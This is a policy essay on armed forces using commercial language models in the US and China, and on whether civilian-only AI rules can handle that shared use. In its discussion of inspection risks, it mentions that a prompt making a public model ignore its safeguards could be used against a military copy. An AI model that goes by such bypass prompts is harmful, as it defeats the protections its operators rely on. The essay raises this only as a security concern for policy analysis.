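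The listing has limited direct effects. It imposes no formal sanctions but bars the companies from future Pentagon contracts, according to Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026). The ban on direct contracts took effect on 30 June. The listing does not stop the PLA, or a company such as Airbnb, from downloading Qwen. Chinese companies worry more about their reputations and tougher measures later, according to Liu's *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (2026).

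Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021, the law behind the Pentagon's list, covers companies that the PLA owns or controls and "military-civil fusion contributors". A company can count as a contributor because it has a research partnership with China's industry ministry or is based in a military-civil fusion zone, so being listed does not prove that it has armed the PLA. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Why Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are on Pentagon's list* (2026) see the list as a guide to how Washington views the ties between China's companies and its armed forces.

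Alibaba and Baidu reject the label. Alibaba denied having military ties and threatened legal action, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). China's foreign ministry has called earlier versions of the list discriminatory. Alibaba did not answer when Reuters asked in 2025 about military use of Qwen. That question is narrower than whether Alibaba is a military company, since it could truthfully say that it has no PLA contract for Qwen while PLA units use the model.

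In November 2025, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo with a more serious charge, which accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba denied it. The alleged conduct would be active help, but the accusation rests on intelligence that outsiders cannot check. Public records on Qwen show only that PLA buyers want it and that suppliers and researchers have proposed building on it.

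### Visits to Zhipu

The closest thing to public evidence of active help to the military concerns Zhipu, which has attracted less attention than DeepSeek or Alibaba. The US Commerce Department restricted exports to the company in January 2025, saying its research aided China's military modernisation. The House committees have since reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees identify the unit as the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force, whose work is thought to include electronic spying and warfare.

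The committees have "moderate confidence" that the visits point to a channel between the unit and the company. IANS notes that their report does not describe what the visitors discussed. The visitors could have been arranging for Zhipu to adapt a model, attending a sales demonstration, or inspecting the company's security. Repeated visits make a working relationship more likely than a single visit would, but they do not show that Zhipu gave the unit anything it could not have downloaded. The committees also prepared a classified annex, which may contain more information.

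## Where the cases agree and differ

Armed forces that use a commercial model can share several things with its civilian users: the developer, the training run, the base weights, a fine-tuned variant, the computers that host the model, and the kinds of work they use it for. In the table, "shared" means that both groups depend on the same thing.

| Case | Company | Training run and base weights | Variant | Hosting | Who can see the military use | Who can stop it |
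|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** (classified work) | Shared | Probably shared | Unknown | Separate cloud | The Pentagon; OpenAI says it can too | The Pentagon; whether OpenAI may block a lawful use is unknown |
| **Google** (classified work) | Shared | Probably shared | Much the same model, perhaps with looser filters | Separate | The Pentagon; reportedly not Google on air-gapped networks | The Pentagon; Google reportedly has no veto |
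| **Anthropic** (until 2026) | Shared | Probably shared | Claude Gov, also offered to civilian agencies | Separate for classified work | The Pentagon; not Anthropic | The Pentagon; Anthropic could only withhold new models |
| **Llama** (in China) | Meta made the model but did not supply it | Shared | Made by the researchers | Unknown, probably their own computers | The researchers and their institutions; not Meta | The same institutions; not Meta |
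| **DeepSeek** | Made the model; direct help to the PLA unproven | Shared | Unknown for most projects | Mostly the buyer's own network | The PLA; DeepSeek's view unknown | The PLA; probably not DeepSeek |
| **Qwen** | Alibaba made the model and denies military ties | Shared | Unknown for most projects | Mostly the buyer's own network | The PLA; Alibaba's view unknown | The PLA; probably not Alibaba |

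No US developer has said which training run its classified model came from, so "probably shared" is an inference from cost. Pre-training is so expensive that a company has little reason to repeat it for one customer. Google has also said it gives the Pentagon access to its "commercial models". The evidence on Anthropic is more ambiguous, because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes Claude Gov as "dedicated models for national security users", which could mean fine-tuned versions or models from a separate training run. There is less doubt about Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen, because military researchers and buyers named the public models they used or wanted.

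### Where civilian and military users part

Civilian and military users share the most at the training run and in the base weights. They share less at stages closer to the user, though the decline is uneven.

Military users of a model do not always deal with the company that trained it. Meta trained Llama but had no part in building ChatBIT from it, so an inspector reading Meta's customer records would have found no trace of the PLA. The same would be true at DeepSeek or Alibaba if PLA units only download their models.

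The model variant is also a poor way to distinguish military from civilian use. Google appears to supply soldiers and civilians with much the same model, and Anthropic offered Claude Gov to Congress and the courts. Where a model is hosted separates the two uses more clearly, but only for classified work. The California court found that in June 2025 the government approved Claude for FedRAMP High and for the Pentagon's Impact Levels 4 and 5. A civilian agency and a military office could then use the same model for sensitive unclassified work.

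Many tasks also overlap, since military staff, like office workers, use these models for paperwork, translation and code. Strike planning is an exception, and military use of AI for it has grown quickly. In November 2024 Fortune (2024) described much of the US military's work with generative AI as small projects and tests. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that US forces had used Maven in strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, according to Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026). That is about 340 a day. Stanley was describing the whole Maven system, so his figure does not show how much of the work a commercial language model did.

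### What developers can still see and stop

Developers lose different kinds of control when their models move onto classified networks and when they release the weights. On a classified network, a developer may be unable to see what users ask. According to The Intercept, when Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether US forces had used Anthropic's tools in a strike that killed Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know. A developer in that position can still withhold its next model, whereas one that has published its weights has no such leverage over people who are content with the version they have.

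OpenAI says it can check the Pentagon's use for itself, though no outsider has confirmed this. If it can, it does not fit this pattern. One developer would then be able to see how its models are used in a classified deployment while another could not, and the contract and technical set-up would matter more than the secrecy of the network.

Military customers can also lack information about the models they use. The Brennan Center questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to check proprietary AI systems and monitor their performance. When a closed model runs on a classified network, the Pentagon may not know how the developer trained it, and the developer may not know how staff use it. An army that downloads an open-weight model rarely gets the training data, but it can examine and test the weights freely. Open release therefore gives the user more knowledge of the model as well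 as more control over it.

### The United States and China

The Pentagon needed the consent of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because their best models are closed, while the PLA could download Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. This difference comes more from how companies release their models than from the two political systems. The Pentagon can run the open-weight gpt-oss without asking OpenAI, and if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, the PLA would have to request or demand them.

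Both governments can put strong pressure on AI developers. The US government used supply-chain designations and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and President Trump warned Anthropic of "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the phase-out. Anthropic still refused and suffered serious consequences. Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, and there is no public record of a Chinese AI developer refusing the military, though such a refusal might not become public. Chinese developers may be willing, may comply under pressure, or may never have been asked.

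The courts are the clearest difference between the cases. Anthropic could sue the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It won in California but lost in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", so being able to sue did not guarantee protection. The litigation also put on record how the Pentagon tests Claude and what Anthropic can see. No comparable record exists for a Chinese model.

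US officials also have to answer questions in public. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst worried that policy was lagging behind the Pentagon's plans. The administration had asked to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Working Group from $225 million to $55 billion. According to Fudan University's account, Emil Michael conceded that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating".

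American contracts are much less open to the public than American courts. The Intercept had to sue to get even a redacted set of contracts. The PLA publicly advertises many of its unclassified purchases, sometimes naming the model and the chip, so the Chinese record can be more specific than the American one about what a military unit asked for.

The evidence on the United States covers contract terms and disputes well and includes some reports of use in combat. The evidence on China covers demand and research well but contains little about contract terms or operations. The United States also fought a war in 2026, so reporters and senators had specific strikes to ask about.

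### A Chinese view of American practice

In the Fudan University article, Zhang Aoran argues that the Pentagon's use of several suppliers weakens each company's power to enforce its usage policy. The remaining limits come from contracts, network rules and operational needs, and a company's published principles may never become verifiable.

Zhang does not simply take the companies' side. A developer that kept its own restrictions inside classified systems would be making some security decisions without a democratic mandate, which is close to the Pentagon's own argument. Zhang would prefer tiered rules that neither companies nor the military could set alone. For high-risk uses, the military would have to keep five kinds of record:

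1. The model version and its safety settings.
2. The sources and dates of the input data.
3. The model's outputs, with measures of confidence.
4. Logs of human review, including cases where someone overrode the model.
5. The commander's authorisation and the legal review.

These records would matter most after a strike like the one that killed schoolchildren in the Iranian town of Minab. Zhang writes that public material does not show that any AI system caused the school to be hit. With the five records, an investigator could find out whether a model had ranked the target, how old the data was and how long a person spent checking it.

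The proposal would suit any army, but Zhang applies it only to the United States. About a paragraph covers China, describing its approach as more reliant on state planning, civil-military fusion and centralised procurement. Zhang adds that both countries face risks of unintended escalation and weak human control. Although Zhang writes from a leading Chinese university, the article cites foreign sources, CSET and Reuters, for what the PLA buys and builds, while it uses Senate testimony and leaked contract terms to study the American armed forces. One article does not establish the Chinese government's view.

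### Catching cheats without exposing secrets

Zhang also points out that other countries have few ways to verify how an army uses a private company's model on a classified network. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe help explain why this is hard to fix in *Dual Use Deception* (*International Organization*, 2023). They argue that arms control depends on a trade-off between detection and disclosure. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but the more they see, the more they learn about weapons and industries that the agreement does not cover. If no level of inspection can catch cheating without revealing too much, states will not agree to inspections.

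Vaynman and Volpe rate technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian activity. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which partly depends on how cheap each extra unit is. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely, which is more dangerous if integration is high.

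The first scale can change, as it did for rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted inspections, which the Soviets rejected. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in hardened silos while larger space rockets took off from well-known open sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits.

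Civilian and military nuclear technology remained hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about the rest of a country's military. Anti-satellite weapons were both hard to distinguish from civilian technology and risky to open to inspection. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and the Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. By then satellites also supported much of each side's conventional forces, and the Reagan administration thought inspections would reveal too much. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of problems the "dead zone".

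The paper tests the theory on 29 cases covering 24 technologies. It codes 23 cases as strong support, one as moderate support and five as neutral. Some of the strong cases are weaker evidence than that label suggests. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support because no treaty limits them, but the list of outcomes mentions no proposed treaty for them, while it does for drones and cyber weapons.

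Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI as a whole to fall in the dead zone. Rating each layer of a commercial model separately suggests a more mixed picture.

| Layer | Can an inspector tell military from civilian? | Integration | What inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Hardly; the same organisation serves both | High | Business with every customer |
| **Training run** | No; the model has no users yet | Mixed: many later uses, but few and costly runs | Training methods and data |
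| **Base weights** | No; every copy is identical | Very high; copies cost almost nothing | Nothing new if public; the main trade secret if closed |
| **Military variant** | Sometimes, by testing what it knows or refuses | High | Any secret material used in training |
| **Hosting** | Often, for classified networks | High | Other systems on the same network |
| **Use** | Often, with access to requests and answers | High | Military operations |

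Frontier training runs are the closest match to nuclear plants. They are few and expensive, and an inspector who visited one would see no military operations. Inspection would mainly put commercial secrets at risk, and Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments guard military secrets more closely than economic ones. On their theory, governments should accept inspection most readily at the training layer, where it reveals the least about military use.

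Countries could make military AI easier to identify by keeping it in dedicated data centres, much as they keep missiles in silos that satellites can count. However, a satellite cannot tell which model is running inside a building, and staff could copy weights from a civilian server to a military one far faster than anyone could move a missile.

For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states control behaviour rather than capabilities, accepting that they will discover violations only after the damage is done. This could work for a rule against attacking hospitals, since outsiders can see the wreckage, but it would work badly for a rule on how AI may choose targets. As Minab shows, outsiders can establish that a missile hit near a school without learning whether a model helped select any targets.

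### Where the theory fits poorly

Vaynman and Volpe excluded enabling technologies, means of production, and components such as microprocessors from their data. A general-purpose language model is mostly an enabling technology, so it would not have qualified. They write that most of the excluded technologies would rate as indistinguishable and highly integrated, and that no international agreement limits them. They attribute the absence of agreements partly to a lack of benefit from restraint. Their cases therefore cannot show what happens when states have strong reasons to limit an enabling technology, as they may with frontier AI.

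The theory also assumes that the state holds the secrets. With a closed commercial model, the developer holds some of them, so a government that agreed to an inspection might be unable to answer questions about the training. For the base weights of open-weight models, the trade-off largely disappears, because a foreign inspector can examine DeepSeek's R1 as freely as the PLA can without exposing any secrets. But examining the weights doesn't show who else has downloaded them, so detection still fails.

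Vaynman and Volpe study agreements that limit weapons, which a government would cheat on by disguising military work as civilian. If an agency could inspect only civilian AI, a government would be tempted to do the opposite and call a civilian project military to keep inspectors out.

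## How existing civilian-only rules treat a model with military users

When an army uses a commercial model, rules limited to civilian AI generally still cover the base model and the public version. It is much less clear whether they cover the army's own variant. Governments have adopted three texts with this limit: the European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, and a UN resolution that created a scientific panel on AI. The International AI Organization (IAIO) that Trager and colleagues designed is still a proposal.

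Claude is a good test case because Anthropic sold it to the public, supplied Claude Gov for classified networks, and also offered Claude Gov to civilian agencies. The table assumes both versions came from one base model, which Anthropic has not confirmed. It also assumes the customers are in a country bound by the rule in question. EU law, for example, does not govern what the Pentagon runs in the United States.

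| Text | Base model | Public Claude | Claude Gov | Where the text is silent or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | In, under the duties on makers of general-purpose models | In | Out if sold only for military, defence or national security purposes; in if also sold for civilian ones | Whether the model duties cover a variant sold only to a defence ministry |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Mostly out during research; in once it is part of an available system | In, though each country chooses how to regulate companies | Out for defence; optional for national security; in for other public bodies | Models as distinct from systems |
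| **UN panel** | In | In | Military use out | Intelligence agencies; findings about a shared base model |
| **IAIO proposal** | In | In | In if the test is who built it; out if the test is how people use it | Which test decides |

### The EU AI Act and the word "exclusively"

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems from the law "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the organisation involved is a ministry or a private company.

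Because of the words "where and in so far", the "exclusively" test applies separately to each sale or use. A company can therefore have duties under the Act for a product even though an army's use of that product is outside the Act. Recital 24, a passage in the Act's preamble that guides how courts read the exclusion, covers the main combinations of military and civilian use.

| Situation | Result |
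|---|---|
| A company sells a system only for military purposes | Out |
| A company sells one system for military and civilian purposes | In, and the company must comply |
| An army uses a system sold for civilian purposes, modified or not | The army's use is out; the company keeps its duties for the civilian product |
| A civilian body starts using a military system | In, and that body must make sure the system complies |

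If Anthropic sold Claude Gov only to a European defence ministry, the Act would not cover the system, but it would if Anthropic also offered the system to a parliament and the courts, as it did in the United States. Even then, the ministry could use it for defence without following the Act. A developer could therefore take a variant out of the Act by refusing civilian customers, without changing the model.

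*AI governance for defense across military, dual-use and civilian AI*, by the compliance company Modulos, similarly describes the exclusion as narrow and puts dual-use AI inside the Act. But a system within the Act's scope may be subject to few requirements. The Act's heaviest rules for systems apply to listed high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, and Modulos gives 2 December 2027 as their starting date. Most of these rules would probably not apply to an office assistant for a parliament.

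Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems outside the EU if their output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For example, a US command in Germany could use Claude Gov on a server in Virginia without bringing the system under the Act.

The reasons for the exclusion are mainly constitutional. For defence, Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* sets out the argument that public international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. The EU's treaties also leave national security to its member states.

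"National security" may be harder to apply than "military". Police work stays within the AI Act, but a counter-terrorism unit may use the same system for both police and intelligence work. Verfassungsblog, a legal site, notes that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice, and that negotiators settled the exclusion in the final stage of talks. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that EU privacy law still applied to telecoms companies when governments required them to keep or hand over data for national security. Verfassungsblog says a future ruling might bring the AI Act into line with the court's case law. That could narrow the exclusion for private suppliers such as Anthropic, even if ministries kept it.

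Where a country's AI law excludes defence, separate and often unpublished rules apply, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. When those rules are unpublished, outsiders cannot tell whether a system outside the civilian law faces strict military rules or none.

### Does the exclusion reach general-purpose models?

Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. Public Claude is a system, and so is Claude Gov once a ministry can type questions into it. The underlying weights are a general-purpose AI model, and the Act sets separate duties for companies that make such models.

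Article 53 requires those companies to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Under Article 55, makers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

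The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", while Article 2(6), which exempts scientific research, covers "AI systems or AI models". The omission of models from the military exclusion therefore appears deliberate. The natural reading is that Anthropic must meet the Act's duties for models for any base model it sells to the public in the EU, even if an army also uses it, and nothing in the Act suggests otherwise.

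The rules are less clear for a model that a company supplies only to a defence ministry. Read literally, Article 2(3) does not exclude it. But the first part of the same article protects member states' powers over national security, and the reasons in Recital 24 apply as much to military models as to military systems. A court would probably be reluctant to make a ministry's supplier publish a summary of secret training data.

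Claude Gov falls between these cases if it is a fine-tuned version of a public model. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, rather than as a new model. This supports applying the duties to the fine-tuning. The counterargument is that the fine-tuning served only an excluded purpose.

The Act does not specify whether a serious failure during an excluded use counts as a reportable incident. If a flaw in the shared base model caused such a failure on a classified network, the same flaw could affect hospitals using the public version, so regulators would want to know about it. But a developer that cannot see the network might never learn of the failure.

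### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature by both members and non-members. The Convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people develop and use AI systems, but it doesn't create a body to inspect AI companies.

Article 3 treats defence and national security differently. Article 3(4) excludes defence entirely: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." In its proposal that the EU join, the European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps the whole organisation out of defence.

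Under Article 3(2), a country "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it still follows international law and respects its own democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls this a "blanket exemption", which describes its breadth well, but the exemption is optional. A government could still apply the Convention to its spy agencies, whereas it could not bring defence into the treaty under Article 3(4).

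Neither paragraph includes the word "exclusively". The Convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, so it can cover some activities involving a system and not others. Under its official Explanatory Report, the treaty applies to dual-use systems insofar as they are intended for purposes unrelated to national security. If a defence ministry, an intelligence agency and a court all used Claude Gov, the Convention would cover the court's use but not the ministry's, and covering the agency's use would be optional.

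The Convention also treats public and private bodies differently. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links this compromise to the Convention's origin as a negotiated treaty. Under Article 3(1), countries must apply the Convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, which could include a company running Claude for a court. For other companies, such as Anthropic when it sells Claude to ordinary customers, each country can either apply the Convention's obligations or take other suitable measures.

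Article 3(3) of the treaty generally excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available, unless testing could interfere with human rights or democracy. Training a frontier base model would therefore usually fall outside the treaty, whoever its future users were. The exemption is not specific to military use, but it covers the stage that civilian and military users are most likely to share. Once the model is part of an available product, the treaty applies to the activities around that product.

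### The UN panel and its first report

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members review research and publish an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They cannot inspect companies or make rules, so a model is within the Panel's scope if members may study and write about it.

Resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), also set up an annual Dialogue on AI governance between governments and other groups. It limits the work of both bodies to "the non-military domain".

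Negotiators widened this limit between drafts. A June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), applied it only to the resolution, which would not cover "the development or use" of AI for military purposes. The July draft extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and dropped the words "development or use". The final version therefore does not specify whether developing a model for both civilian and military customers is a military matter.

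The limit appears only in the resolution's preamble. The numbered paragraphs, which create the Panel and set its tasks, refer to artificial intelligence without exception. Panel members read the limit strictly, though they could have argued that the preamble was only guidance. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), published in July, they wrote that the resolution "explicitly limits" their work. They left out military applications, lethal autonomous weapons, and chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military.

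Yet the report discusses several models that have military users. It credits Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek with spreading open-weight AI around the world, and warns that developers can do almost nothing to prevent misuse after release. That passage covers crop forecasts and medical imaging but not the Chinese military projects built on the same models. The report also describes how models such as Anthropic's Mythos find software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. It calls this a "dual-use tension" because attackers and defenders can use the same ability. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos by then.

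In practice, the Panel studies models that civilians and the military share, but leaves out the military users. This works well for basic facts about the technology, because a flaw in a model's reasoning is the same whoever uses it. It works less well for risk, because the Panel can warn about a criminal using a model to attack a power grid but not about an army using the same model to do so. Accordingly, in its section on gaps in the evidence, the Panel asks about chemical and biological misuse by "non-State actors".

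The Panel argues that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, "including model, tools, environment and users", because testing the model alone does not show how the system will behave. But under the limit, the Panel is not allowed to examine the tools, environment or users when Claude Gov runs on a classified network.

The UN limit is narrower than the European ones in one respect, because it mentions the military but not national security. A civilian spy agency's use of Claude Gov would not clearly fall within the military domain. The Panel already writes about AI and mass surveillance as a threat to privacy, so it could probably study such a case, though its members might find the politics difficult.

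*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), written for SIPRI, describes other forums where UN members discuss military AI. A group of government experts has worked on lethal autonomous weapons since 2017, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026. Most of these talks are still about terms and concerns. In 2025 the experts were still debating whether to include the word "lethal" in their description of the weapons. A forum that focuses on weapons also has little reason to examine how a company trained a chatbot, so civilian and military discussions could both overlook a risk that begins in a shared training run.

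The resolution allows the General Assembly to reconsider the Panel's terms, including the limit, during a review of its digital policy in the session that begins in September 2027.

### The certification proposal

Trager and colleagues designed the IAIO to certify countries rather than companies or models. The system would work in six steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards, mainly for frontier models that could threaten the public.
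2. Each country puts the standards into its own law. One option is to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and the data centres they use.
3. Before training a large model, a developer tells its national regulator about the data, methods and hardware. The developer or an outside tester then assesses the risks.
4. The IAIO checks whether the country has adopted the standards and whether its regulator can enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
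5. Certified countries refuse imports that involve AI from uncertified countries at any point in their supply chains. They can also refuse to export AI chips and models to those countries.
6. In a stricter version, a country must write these trade bans into its own law before it can be certified.

Treaties are often weak because each government would rather leave the burden of punishing violators to others. The sixth step addresses this problem. If the bans are already law everywhere, they take effect unless governments act to stop them. But if one large market left, others might follow.

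Aviation already works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, but it cannot ground a plane. The US aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines if it falls short of international standards. AI is harder to stop at a border than an aircraft, and Trager and colleagues accept that trade controls would have to develop further to deal with software.

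They argued for starting with civilian AI partly because private companies were ahead and arms control was slow. They did not think military AI was safer. They expected rivalry between armed forces to be more severe than competition between companies, and thought countries that had fallen behind might cut the most corners. They also expected civilian rules to improve military AI indirectly, because armed forces depend on civilian technology and suppliers. That argument is stronger now that the Pentagon buys commercial models, because a safety test on the base model would also benefit its military users.

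### Which models would need a licence?

Trager and colleagues suggest licensing any model trained with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that regulators would adjust over time. A common estimate is that training takes six calculations per weight for each token of data. Meta trained LLaMA-13B, the model behind ChatBIT, on about a trillion tokens, which gives roughly 8 × 10²² calculations, so it would have fallen well below the limit. DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion weights for each of its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which gives roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴, so it would have needed a licence.

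A military variant made by fine-tuning would rarely reach the limit on its own. The regulator would oversee it through the base model's licence, which could include rules on fine-tuning, exporting and copying the weights. Under such a licence, Anthropic might need approval to make Claude Gov, unless the licensing system did not cover that variant.

Whether Claude Gov counted as civilian depends on which of the paper's two tests is used. It probably did if the test is who built the model, because a private company built it and chose its terms. If the test is "the application context of the technology", its work on a classified network did not count as civilian. The paper has no rule for cases where the two tests give different results.

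A test based on who built the model would also let a government move a model out of the system. If the Pentagon had carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic and ordered a new variant, the government could have argued that the company was building under the state's direct authority, even if the engineers, chips and base model had all stayed the same.

The proposed licence raises a similar problem for data centres, whose operators would have to report customers who train frontier models or use them for high-risk purposes. Amazon and Microsoft host both civilian and military work, and the licence has no stated exception for a defence ministry's account. A government would almost certainly demand such an exception, and customers could then use it to keep a civilian project from being reported.

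Military variants could be easier to include because the IAIO would leave the inspection of leading companies to their national regulators. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, sends its own inspectors into nuclear plants. Trager and colleagues chose national inspection to protect trade secrets, but it would protect military secrets too. An American regulator with security clearance could test Claude Gov without showing it to a foreign official. Other countries would have to trust the result, however, and the IAIO could check only whether the regulator was generally competent.

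### Proposals that do not stop at civilian AI

Some proposals avoid having to define "civilian" by covering everyone. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an "IAEA for AI". Trager and colleagues understood this as applying to both civilian and military uses, and thought it desirable but likely to take a long time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that would limit the size of training runs and track the chips needed for them. The limit would apply regardless of who will use the model. If public Claude and Claude Gov came from one training run, inspectors would apply the limit once, before either product existed. But a defence ministry that wanted to train its own large model would have to accept the same limit and checks, and civilian-only proposals were designed to avoid demanding that.

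## Does shared use make a civilian-only mandate incoherent?

The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe's treaty and the proposed International AI Organization (IAIO) draw the line between civilian and military AI in different places. A sceptic could conclude that at the frontier there is no line to draw, so an agency limited to civilian AI would have no coherent job. The argument has four steps:

1. An agency with a civilian-only mandate must sort what it regulates into civilian and military.
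2. At the frontier, the same companies, training runs and base weights serve both kinds of user.
3. If shared things fall inside the mandate, the agency inspects military assets. If they fall outside, a single defence contract exempts a frontier developer.
4. So the mandate is either not civilian-only or misses the frontier.

The claim about shared use is mostly sound. Fudan University's article notes that American military AI used to consist of separate projects, such as image recognition or the control of unmanned vehicles. Commercial models are now part of the armed forces' infrastructure. Shared use of US training runs is still an inference.

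Step 3 of the argument wrongly assumes that an agency must cover every use of a shared product or none. The EU applies its rules to each sale or use, so a company keeps its duties for a public product after an army buys it. Civil aviation, one of the models for the IAIO, works in a similar way. The Chicago Convention of 1944 covers civil aircraft but not those that armed forces, customs or police use. For example, the US Navy's P-8 patrol plane is a modified Boeing 737. Regulators do not inspect the Navy when they certify the airliner, and Boeing still had to follow the civil rules after the Navy ordered the P-8.

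The comparison is imperfect because an enemy can more easily exploit what an inspector learns about a model. An inspector who finds a prompt that makes the public version ignore its safeguards may have found a way to disrupt the military's copy. Inspecting a shared model therefore creates a security risk, though a much smaller one than watching military operations would.

People who call a civilian-only mandate incoherent may mean that no rule can consistently determine which models are covered, that nobody could check compliance, that the mandate would exempt the AI that matters most, or that states would refuse it. The evidence contradicts the claim about consistency and gives most support to the one about exemptions. Whether anyone could check compliance depends on whether the mandate covers training or use. States' responses are harder to predict, but states would probably resist a broader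 mandate more.

### Four tests on three invented models

Suppose an agency had to deal with these models:

- **The model with a military variant.** A company sells a model to the public and fine-tunes a version for a classified military network.
- **The PLA adaptation.** A company publishes a model's weights, and a PLA institute downloads them and fine-tunes them for intelligence work.
- **The classified-only model.** A company trains a model from scratch for a defence ministry, which uses it only for classified work.

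The agency could decide what is civilian based on who developed a model, what it was trained for, whether civilians use the same weights, or how each user applies it. In the table, "inside" means within the civilian mandate.

| Test | Model with a military variant | PLA adaptation | Classified-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Both versions inside | Base model inside; the institute's version outside | Inside if the company counts as the developer; outside if the ministry does |
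| **Purpose of training** | Base model inside; variant outside | Base model inside; the institute's version outside | Outside |
| **Weights** | Base model inside; variant too, if altered copies count | Base model inside; the institute's version too, if altered copies count | Outside |
| **Use** | Public use inside; classified use outside | Civilian use inside; the institute's use outside | Outside |

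Under all four tests, the mandate covers the base model when the public can use it. The tests give different results for altered copies and for models that a ministry orders from a company. Its drafters would have to decide how to treat those cases, as with most laws, but that does not make the mandate inconsistent.

The developer test is easy to apply because outsiders usually know who trained a model, and Trager and his co-authors have mostly relied on it. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* (Trager, Kreps and Harack) excludes systems "built by states for military or intelligence purposes". *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) repeats the longer definition, which depends on the state's direct authority. Read literally, the shorter wording would bring the classified-only model into a civilian mandate, because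 a company built it. Trager, Kreps and Harack can hardly have intended that, so a treaty's exclusion would need to cover models that a state orders as well as those it builds.

A test based on purpose would avoid that result, but pre-training a general-purpose model rarely has a single purpose. The Pentagon briefs its suppliers partly to inform what they develop and release. If those briefings influenced a public model, an inspector would need the company's internal records to judge how far its training served a military purpose. A treaty could instead presume that any model sold to the public was trained for a civilian purpose.

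With a test based on weights, an inspector who had both files could often tell that one model came from the other, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. But the army would have to hand over its file. The use test comes closest to what most people mean by "civilian" and gives a clear answer for all three models, but it is the hardest to check, especially on a classified network.

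An agency does not have to use the same test for every activity. It could cover large training runs and public releases but exclude whatever armed forces later do with the models on their own networks. That rule would be consistent, though it might not be good policy.

Shared use is a problem for rules that cover only military AI, as it is for rules that cover only civilian AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes rules on computing power for military systems alone, to avoid holding back civilian innovation. Under such rules, a company could train a public model of any size, and an army could then adapt it with very little computing power of its own.

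### Covering everything that is not exclusively military

The EU's approach is the best answer to the fear that one defence contract would exempt a frontier developer. If a mandate exempts only AI that is exclusively military, a company that sells its public model to an army must still follow the rules for that model unless it gives up its civilian customers.

The strongest objection is that a company or government could relabel a project as exclusively military. Doing this for a whole frontier model would be expensive because the company would have to give up its public customers. One of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts, worth at most $200 million, might not cover the cost of a single model.

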